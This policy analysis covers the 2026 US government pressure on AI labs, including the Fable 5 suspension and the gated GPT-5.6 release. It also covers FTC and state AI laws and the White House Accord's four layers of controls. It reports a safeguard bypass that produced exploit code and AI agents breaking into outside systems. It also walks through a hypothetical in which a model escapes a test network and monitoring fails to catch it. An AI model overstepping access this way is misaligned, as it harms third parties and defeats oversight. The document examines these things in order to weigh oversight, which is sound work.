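Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, so a company that keeps one against its own interests usually fears some other consequence. In the summer of 2026, AI companies had good reason to worry about federal officials, who held back three of the most capable American models without any rule written for that purpose. Companies can also face legal penalties for breaking commitments they have published.

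### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on frontier models. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before the release.

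Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

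The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. When they did, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but on 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

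Lutnick argued that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. The worry is reasonable. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An official who believed that someone had broken the safeguards could hardly spend months writing a rule.

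The evidence for this drastic step was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. Lutnick's order barred Canadians and Germans as well as Chinese intelligence officers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

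Lutnick began to relent on 26 June. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Fable 5 remained under the controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

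On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said government researchers at CAISI had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had led to the shutdown, and had found both extraordinarily strong.

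Anthropic published a longer list of promises the same day. The company would give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, share threat reports before publication and provide computing power for government research. Much of this resembles the 2023 commitments on testing and information sharing, but this time the government named a consequence. At the end of Lutnick's letter, quoted by Spencer Fane, Commerce reserves the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

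Anthropic now faces a penalty if it breaks its promises, although no statute requires them. The exact terms of the promises are secret. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for bringing the controls back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. That power may not cover what Anthropic was doing. A person in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology.

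Commerce had for years taken a narrower view of its authority. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), businesses have long relied on three of the department's advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department could already do so. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in specific countries to shut out every foreigner.

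Commerce's best reply would probably concern distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. If access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, selling access looks more like exporting the technology. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a compiled program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

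Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Legal doubts did little to help Anthropic in June. On the evening the letter arrived, the company announced that it would comply but said it disagreed. Wilfully breaking export controls can lead to prison, and a lawsuit usually takes much longer than 18 days. Officials can therefore keep a model off the market for as long as they want, even by using a power that courts might eventually reject.

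### OpenAI and the government's request

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 without a public order requiring it to. It announced the model on 26 June but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information obtained the memo, which is quoted in *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*.

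OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying it did not want this process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend networks. Altman wrote on X that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

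The request went further than OpenAI's own safety promises. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the "critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on Chrome and Firefox code, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete one by itself. OpenAI may have wanted some delay anyway, since it gave benchmarks' inability to capture every danger as a reason for a phased release. But it probably would not have chosen to let officials approve its customers.

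OpenAI had also just watched Anthropic lose its best models for two weeks, so nobody needed to threaten OpenAI for it to see the risk. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the first American frontier model to clear a government access process before general release.

Brad Smith of Microsoft, who wanted more regulation, complained that month about regulation without transparent or complete rules. A company can plan for a 30-day review, but not for one that might begin three days after launch.

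### The unpublished framework

Trump had ordered officials to design a framework for voluntary reviews, which the companies hoped would bring some consistency. Officials and AI companies discussed benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models at home and abroad, according to an early July Financial Times report cited in Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. They invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a briefing on 4 August, and none had seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

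OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote before the meeting that the framework could be an important step if it had defined criteria and timelines. Meta, Google and Anthropic would not comment to CNN. CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* reported that even the companies involved in the talks did not know which officials would lead the reviews or whether the framework would cover models whose weights anyone can download.

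The administration left those open models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. This is a large gap, because developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The gap also matters for Meta, which has published the weights of some models and kept others closed. Officials might want to review a model Meta sells through its own service but not one it gives away.

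The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in practice because Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

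It makes sense for the government to keep its cyber threshold secret, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it. But officials could publish the deadlines, name the person who makes the decision and explain how a company can challenge it, none of which would help a hacker. A company that was not at the briefing may not know enough to decide whether to take part.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". David Sacks, who disagrees with the liberal think tank on nearly everything else in AI policy, had warned Trump in May that voluntary reviews would turn into a de facto licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a more formal alternative, an independent body modelled on FINRA that would give companies a large say in safety reviews. He did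 so partly because the industry had complained about improvised reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission has a more established way of holding companies to what they say. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission explained in a 1983 policy statement what it has to show:

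- a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead customers;
- the customers were acting reasonably;
- the matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or how they behaved.

Suppose an AI company's website tells business customers that outside experts test every major model before release, and the company then releases a model that no outsider has tested. A reasonable customer would believe that the tests had happened. Because the claim is explicit, the FTC would normally presume that it mattered to customers. The FTC would not need to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

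The FTC would have a harder time bringing a deception case over most of the 2023 commitments. The companies made those promises to the White House, so the FTC would want to find the same claims in material that customers relied on. A promise to give a danger "significant attention" may be too vague to mislead anyone. The promises may also not be material to customers, because a person paying for help with emails may not care whether the developer tested for biological weapons risks.

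Deception law does much more to stop a company from lying about its safety practices than from abandoning them, because the company can change its policy before it changes its conduct. Anthropic, for example, explained publicly why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and customers who can read the new policy are not easily misled.

The Federal Trade Commission has enforced voluntary codes before. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy code. Google settled and agreed to 20 years of privacy audits, but paid no fine.

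A first FTC case usually ends with the company signing an order that forbids further misrepresentation and often requires outside assessments. In 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to win money, ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission could not recover customers' losses through the court route it had usually taken. The serious penalties come when a company breaks an order it has already signed. They can exceed $50,000 per violation, and a company with millions of users can commit many violations. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking its order, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking one from 2012.

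A company would therefore probably pay little in fines for its first broken safety promise. In the incentive model, *F* is close to zero until the company is under an order, after which it could be very large.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing Trump's AI Action Plan. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state consumer protection laws, so a company may still face enforcement when the FTC is lenient.

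### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

California's SB 53 solves several of these problems because enforcing it does not require showing that a customer was misled. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they made commitments to the White House. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is complying.

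A developer can still weaken its framework, but if it makes a material change, California now requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to be persuasive. When xAI and Google DeepMind replaced firm promises with looser ones in 2025, neither gave a clear reason.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated amendments with the legislature that brought the act close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

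The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks are acceptable and send officials a report on each model before release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

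Companies that provide models covered by the EU's AI Act must comply with it whether or not they sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. If it sells a covered model in Europe, it still has to show in some other way that it complies. This arrangement is close to the "enforced self-regulation" that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

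The laws differ greatly in how much they can cost a company. A hypothetical developer gives a sense of scale. It has annual revenue of $20 billion and loses $10 million for every day it delays a new model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine | Delay that would cost the invented company as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | About two and a half hours |
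| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About two and a half hours, then about seven |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 60 days |

The company would save $300 million by skipping a promised month of testing. One $1 million fine from California would make almost no difference, even if the company were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so the company would do better to run the tests if it thought the chance of paying that much was above 50%. It would probably put the chance lower, because regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence.

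The comparison understates the pressure from state laws a little. A company could commit several violations with one release, and some of the income from a delayed launch is postponed, not lost. A finding that a company broke its own framework could also frighten customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public by June 2026, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its risks. Even so, the state laws seem to rely more on embarrassment than on money.

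Official pressure can cost a company far more than a state fine. Taking a new model off the market for 18 days would cost the hypothetical company $180 million. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* noted that Anthropic's paying customers had to go elsewhere while rivals pulled ahead.

State laws may not last, either. If Congress passes the pre-emption law that Trump sought in December 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), that law could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act before anyone learns how strictly the states would enforce them.

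### Which promises each can reach

Officials, consumer law and frontier AI statutes have force over different promises.

| Promise | Official pressure | Deception law | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Can delay the release, or stop it | Reaches a company that falsely tells customers it ran the tests | The EU requires tests; the states make a company follow its own plan |
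| Pause if a model is too dangerous | Officials can force a pause on their own judgment | Weak, because the company usually judges the danger | The states enforce what the framework says; the EU can restrict or recall a model |
| Protect model weights | Possible, but officials may not see a weakness | Reaches specific false claims about security | Both the states and the EU cover it |
| Publish safety results | Little sign that officials want this | Reaches false reports, but rarely silence | The states require publication; the EU mostly wants reports sent to officials |
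| Work on climate change or cancer | None | Almost none | None |

A developer can work out most of what SB 53 and the AI Act require by reading them, although nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret words such as "acceptable". Deception law has decades of cases, but hardly any concern promises about catastrophic risk. Official pressure is the hardest to predict. The government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 even though the company had tested the model with the government, reportedly got its approval and warned at launch that some bypasses were inevitable.

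Unpredictable punishment is also a poor way to make companies keep their promises. If officials are as likely to suspend a careful company's model as a careless one's, the threat gives companies no extra reason to keep their word, however severe the punishment. It does give them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials, and perhaps to say less about what their models can do. Lutnick's conditions of 30 June partly fix this by tying the penalty to Anthropic's commitments. But he can also bring the controls back if "circumstances change", so Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its models again.

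## What the September 2026 White House accord adds

Three months after Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted his controls on Anthropic, the company and five others signed a new set of promises with Trump, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Lutnick had threatened to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its June promises, but the Accord has no such threat. Its main addition to the 2023 commitments is a plan for who should check that a company's safety controls work.

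### The weeks before the signing

In the months before the Accord, several AI models had entered computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed four cases of unauthorised access, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents during testing. In September, Nextgov, a news site on federal technology, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

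Much of this came from the companies' own disclosures, which is a point in favour of voluntary openness. But outsiders can't tell how many incidents the companies missed or kept to themselves.

Amodei called for slower frontier development that month, after researchers left Anthropic and warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Musk backed the call. Amodei also pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Trump blamed such worries on "negative forces", Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported. But the midterm elections were five weeks away, and voters in both parties were angry about data centres, so he had a reason to show that somebody was dealing with the risks.

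### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg apparently wrote much of the Accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that he pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* says more cautiously that he helped draft it after talks with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then circulated the proposal among technology leaders, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped build support. In 2023, by contrast, Bruce Reed's White House office worked with the companies on the text of that year's commitments. If a signer supplied the draft this time, it is not surprising that the other signers could accept it.

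Six executives signed alongside Trump on 29 September:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic;
- Sundar Pichai of Google;
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta;
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia;
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI;
- Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Only five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the Accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Apple did not attend, and IBM did not sign either.

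IBM's absence probably matters little for the most dangerous models, because the company mostly sells AI for ordinary business tasks. Microsoft and Amazon matter more because they develop their own models and sell other companies' models through their cloud services. The Accord is meant for companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring pointed out that far more companies deploy such models than train them. Declining to sign doesn't necessarily mean a company wants less oversight. In October, Microsoft's Brad Smith called for evaluation by independent government bodies, which goes well beyond the Accord.

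xAI was the most valuable new name, because it had stayed out of the 2023 commitments and had received a failing grade in the 2026 safety index.

### One fault, four layers

Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, under which a company would:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
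- empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model in a closed network by asking it to solve a security puzzle. The model finds a badly configured server, gets onto the internet and uses a leaked password to log in to a small delivery firm's computers. It copies some files and returns to the puzzle.

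The internal controls should catch the break-in first, with monitoring software detecting unexpected traffic leaving the network and alerting an engineer, who stops the test. If the software misses the traffic, the break-in could go unnoticed for a long time, because the internal team, the auditor and the board all depend largely on what it records. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents were coordinating over the internet.

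After someone raises the alarm, the internal team works out how the model escaped and closes the gap. It should also check whether the engineer got the alert quickly enough. The companies promised to "empower" this team but did not say whether it could halt a training run or overrule a manager who wanted to launch the model on schedule.

The external auditor might not hear about the break-in for months, because the Accord sets no timetable for assessments and does not guarantee the auditor access to incident records. The auditor is also asked to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company had designed its monitoring software to ignore small file transfers, and the model copied only small files, the auditor could truthfully report that the software had worked as intended. A good auditor would also criticise the design,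 but the contract may not require that.

The board committee would receive reports on the incident and would have to make sure the problem was fixed. The Accord does not define what makes a committee independent. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so even outside directors there may find it hard to insist on an expensive delay that he opposes.

If everything worked, the engineers, the internal team, the auditor and some of the directors would all know about the break-in. Under the Accord, the company would not have to tell:

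- the delivery firm whose files the model copied;
- any government agency;
- the other five signers, although they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards;
- its customers or the public.

State law might fill part of this gap. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but copying a few files from a small firm might not count as one. Earlier in September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked for a legal duty to notify organisations whose systems a model broke into. The Accord does not include that duty, which would have helped the delivery firm.

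The government did learn of one real case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the first "action" by a new White House task force on AI. A delivery firm would probably find it much harder to get such a quick response.

### What Trump, the signers and critics said

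Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

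Zuckerberg called the promises "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei sounded less satisfied, saying that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Two months later he asked Congress for much stronger rules.

The signers left room for those rules, but only just. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law. In 2023 the White House had described its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, which was a much clearer statement of where they were supposed to lead. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said after the signing that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety. Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

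National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* noted that the companies had agreed to no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the audits. It still described the promise of independent auditing as valuable, because banks and public companies have long used outside checks on their own managers. The comparison is useful, but a bank's auditor works to detailed standards that the bank didn't write, and the Accord provides none.

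Other critics worried about the auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could profit from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is a good one. The Accord has no process for validating AI auditors. According to Crowell & Moring, California had recently passed laws that set one up.

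Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who had cautiously defended the 2023 commitments, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". The best-known evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly nonprofits. Taking the companies' money could compromise their independence, but without enough money they can't hire the people they need to keep up with six of the richest companies in the world.

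Crowell & Moring warned that the signers' promise to meet regularly could also raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies that fear such lawsuits may keep their shared standards vague, or avoid agreeing on anything that would delay a product.

### Compared with 2023

The Accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments but goes further on how a company should check its own work.

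| | 2023 commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | New models above a set level of capability, mostly when they reach the public | Frontier models during training and deployment, with no definition of "frontier" |
| Specificity | Eight promises, from red-teaming to climate research, most with room for interpretation | Four layers of control; "robust" and "independent" have no definition |
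| Outside checking | Independent experts help to test models | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
| Publication | Safety reports on significant new public releases | None in the Accord; companies later agreed to announce a roadmap for their controls |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing; companies agreed to dates on 3 December |
| Enforcement | No penalty of its own | No penalty of its own |
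| Signers | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six |

The Accord's biggest improvement is probably that it covers training, since the 2023 promise to test models applied only to major public releases. The delivery firm in the example was broken into before the model was released, and the Accord at least requires the developer to watch for such incidents.

But the Accord's four layers omit much of what the older promises covered, including protecting model weights, watermarking, bounties for people who report flaws, and bias and discrimination. The older promises still apply to five of the six signers, because only regulation was meant to end them and the Accord is not a regulation. Google, for example, is still committed to publishing safety reports on its most capable models, while xAI has never made that promise to the White House.

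After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. The Accord improves most on targeting. Five of the six signers are leading developers of frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips but also trains models. The promises suit nearly all the signers, although they would also suit Microsoft and Amazon.

The Accord is not very precise, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company's controls are "robust" or its internal team is sufficiently "empowered". They could more easily settle whether the company has an external auditor or a board committee. Those could be yes-or-no indicators of the kind Wang and colleagues used, but they measure whether a company has set up the right offices more than whether the offices do anything.

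The Accord is weakest on public verification. Audit reports go to the company's board, and the company does not have to publish them or a summary. Researchers who tried to score companies on the Accord might have even less public evidence than Wang and colleagues did, because public reporting was one of the eight promises in 2023.

### The task force and its report

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are:

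- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, it asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to evaluate the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

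As of early October, El Cronista noted, nothing the administration had released gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. Ferguson's presence might still make the signers more careful, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. Clayton has said the group will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators and companies worked out risk models together.

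The group's most useful plan concerns incidents. According to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*, which relays an NDTV report, the group wants protocols under which developers would warn the government in advance about problems and systematically report security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Officials would then be much more likely to hear about the break-in at the delivery firm. They could also compare incidents across companies, which no single auditor can do. But the group did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting, so this reporting may be voluntary too.

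### The December dates

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the White House published them in a post on X that evening.

The accord's wording is firmer for some deadlines than for others. CNA quotes the White House as saying that the signers "committed to" having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. But each company said only that it "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company that lacks minimum standards on 1 February will have broken its commitment, but it can miss the committee date and still say that it tried.

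The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. This order could help if an experienced auditor warns a company that its draft standards are too weak, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice. Each company also sets its own minimum, so it could meet the January deadline with a very low one.

None of the six companies appears to have named an auditor under the Accord by 6 December. OpenAI said in October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. It fired three employees the same month. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and it disputed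 Balesni's claim that it would cut corners on safety. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An auditor will learn much less about a company's controls if the people who run them are afraid to talk.

The next table lists what the companies could publish to show that they met each date. The Accord doesn't require the stronger evidence.

| Date | Milestone | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
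|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company says that it has one | It names the team's leader and explains whether the team can stop a training run |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company says that it has hired one | It names the auditor and publishes the terms on pay, access and publication |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | A general plan | Dated steps that outsiders can check |
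| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The company says that they exist | It publishes them, or the auditor confirms what they require |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | The company says that the committee met | It names the members and reports what they decided |

If all six companies published the stronger evidence by 31 January, it would be a good sign, especially from xAI and Meta, which have done worse than their rivals on safety in outside assessments. If several offered only the weaker kind, outsiders could not tell whether those companies had changed anything. A missed deadline would be easy to spot if the White House or a journalist asked each company about it.

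Even the best result in January would show only that the companies had set up the system. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and an auditor hired in late December will have had about a month by then. The better test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a valuable launch. If the company delays the launch and lets the auditor publish the finding, the Accord will have achieved something the 2023 commitments never required.

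## Whether voluntary programmes delay regulation or prepare it

The six companies that signed the Accord wrote that turning it into law might make sense "over time". Their audits could give Congress a tested practice to copy, or persuade Congress that it need not act. Economists and political scientists have studied both possibilities in older industries, mostly through programmes to reduce pollution. They call the second one pre-emption. In this section, the term means that private rules prevent public ones, except where the text refers to federal law overriding state law.

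### Why companies regulate themselves

People who want a law have to spend time and money learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) theorise that companies can therefore fix just enough of the problem that campaigning is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. The public would gain $70 million after costs, so it campaigns. If companies first adopt voluntary measures worth $40 million, the law would still add $60 million, and the public campaigns anyway. But if the voluntary measures are worth $75 million, the law would add only $25 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so the public does not campaign. The companies avoid the law, and the public gains $75 million instead of $70 million.

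In this simple version, voluntary measures head off a law when

*V* ≥ *B* − *K*

where *V* is what the measures are worth to the public, *B* is what the law would be worth and *K* is the cost of campaigning for it. Since *B* − *K* is also what the public would have gained by campaigning, companies can't buy the public off without leaving it at least as well off. That is the optimistic part of the theory, and it depends on the public knowing what *V* is.

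| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of campaigning | True value of voluntary measures | Does the public campaign? | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary measures | $30m | Nothing | Yes | $70m |
| Strong measures | $30m | $75m | No | $75m |
| Campaigning is very expensive | $90m | $12m | No | $12m |
| The public thinks the measures are worth $75m | $30m | $20m | No | $20m |

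In the third row, the public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned, but it gets very little because companies only have to match a poor alternative. In the last row, the public loses $50 million by trusting the companies. It would also lose if companies withdrew the measures once the campaign had collapsed.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater. This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat of law, though it doesn't show how many laws they avoided.

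Other researchers are less sure that the public gains. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled how regulators, activists and companies act over time, and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and that they depend on companies making a real effort.

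Lyon, one of the theory's three authors, argued in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because activists can still campaign if the voluntary measures disappoint, using the resources they saved by waiting. That argument is reasonable for pollution that people can measure every year, but much less reassuring for frontier AI, where outsiders can't easily tell how good a company's safety work is and the first clear sign of failure could be a disaster.

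### When the government runs the programme

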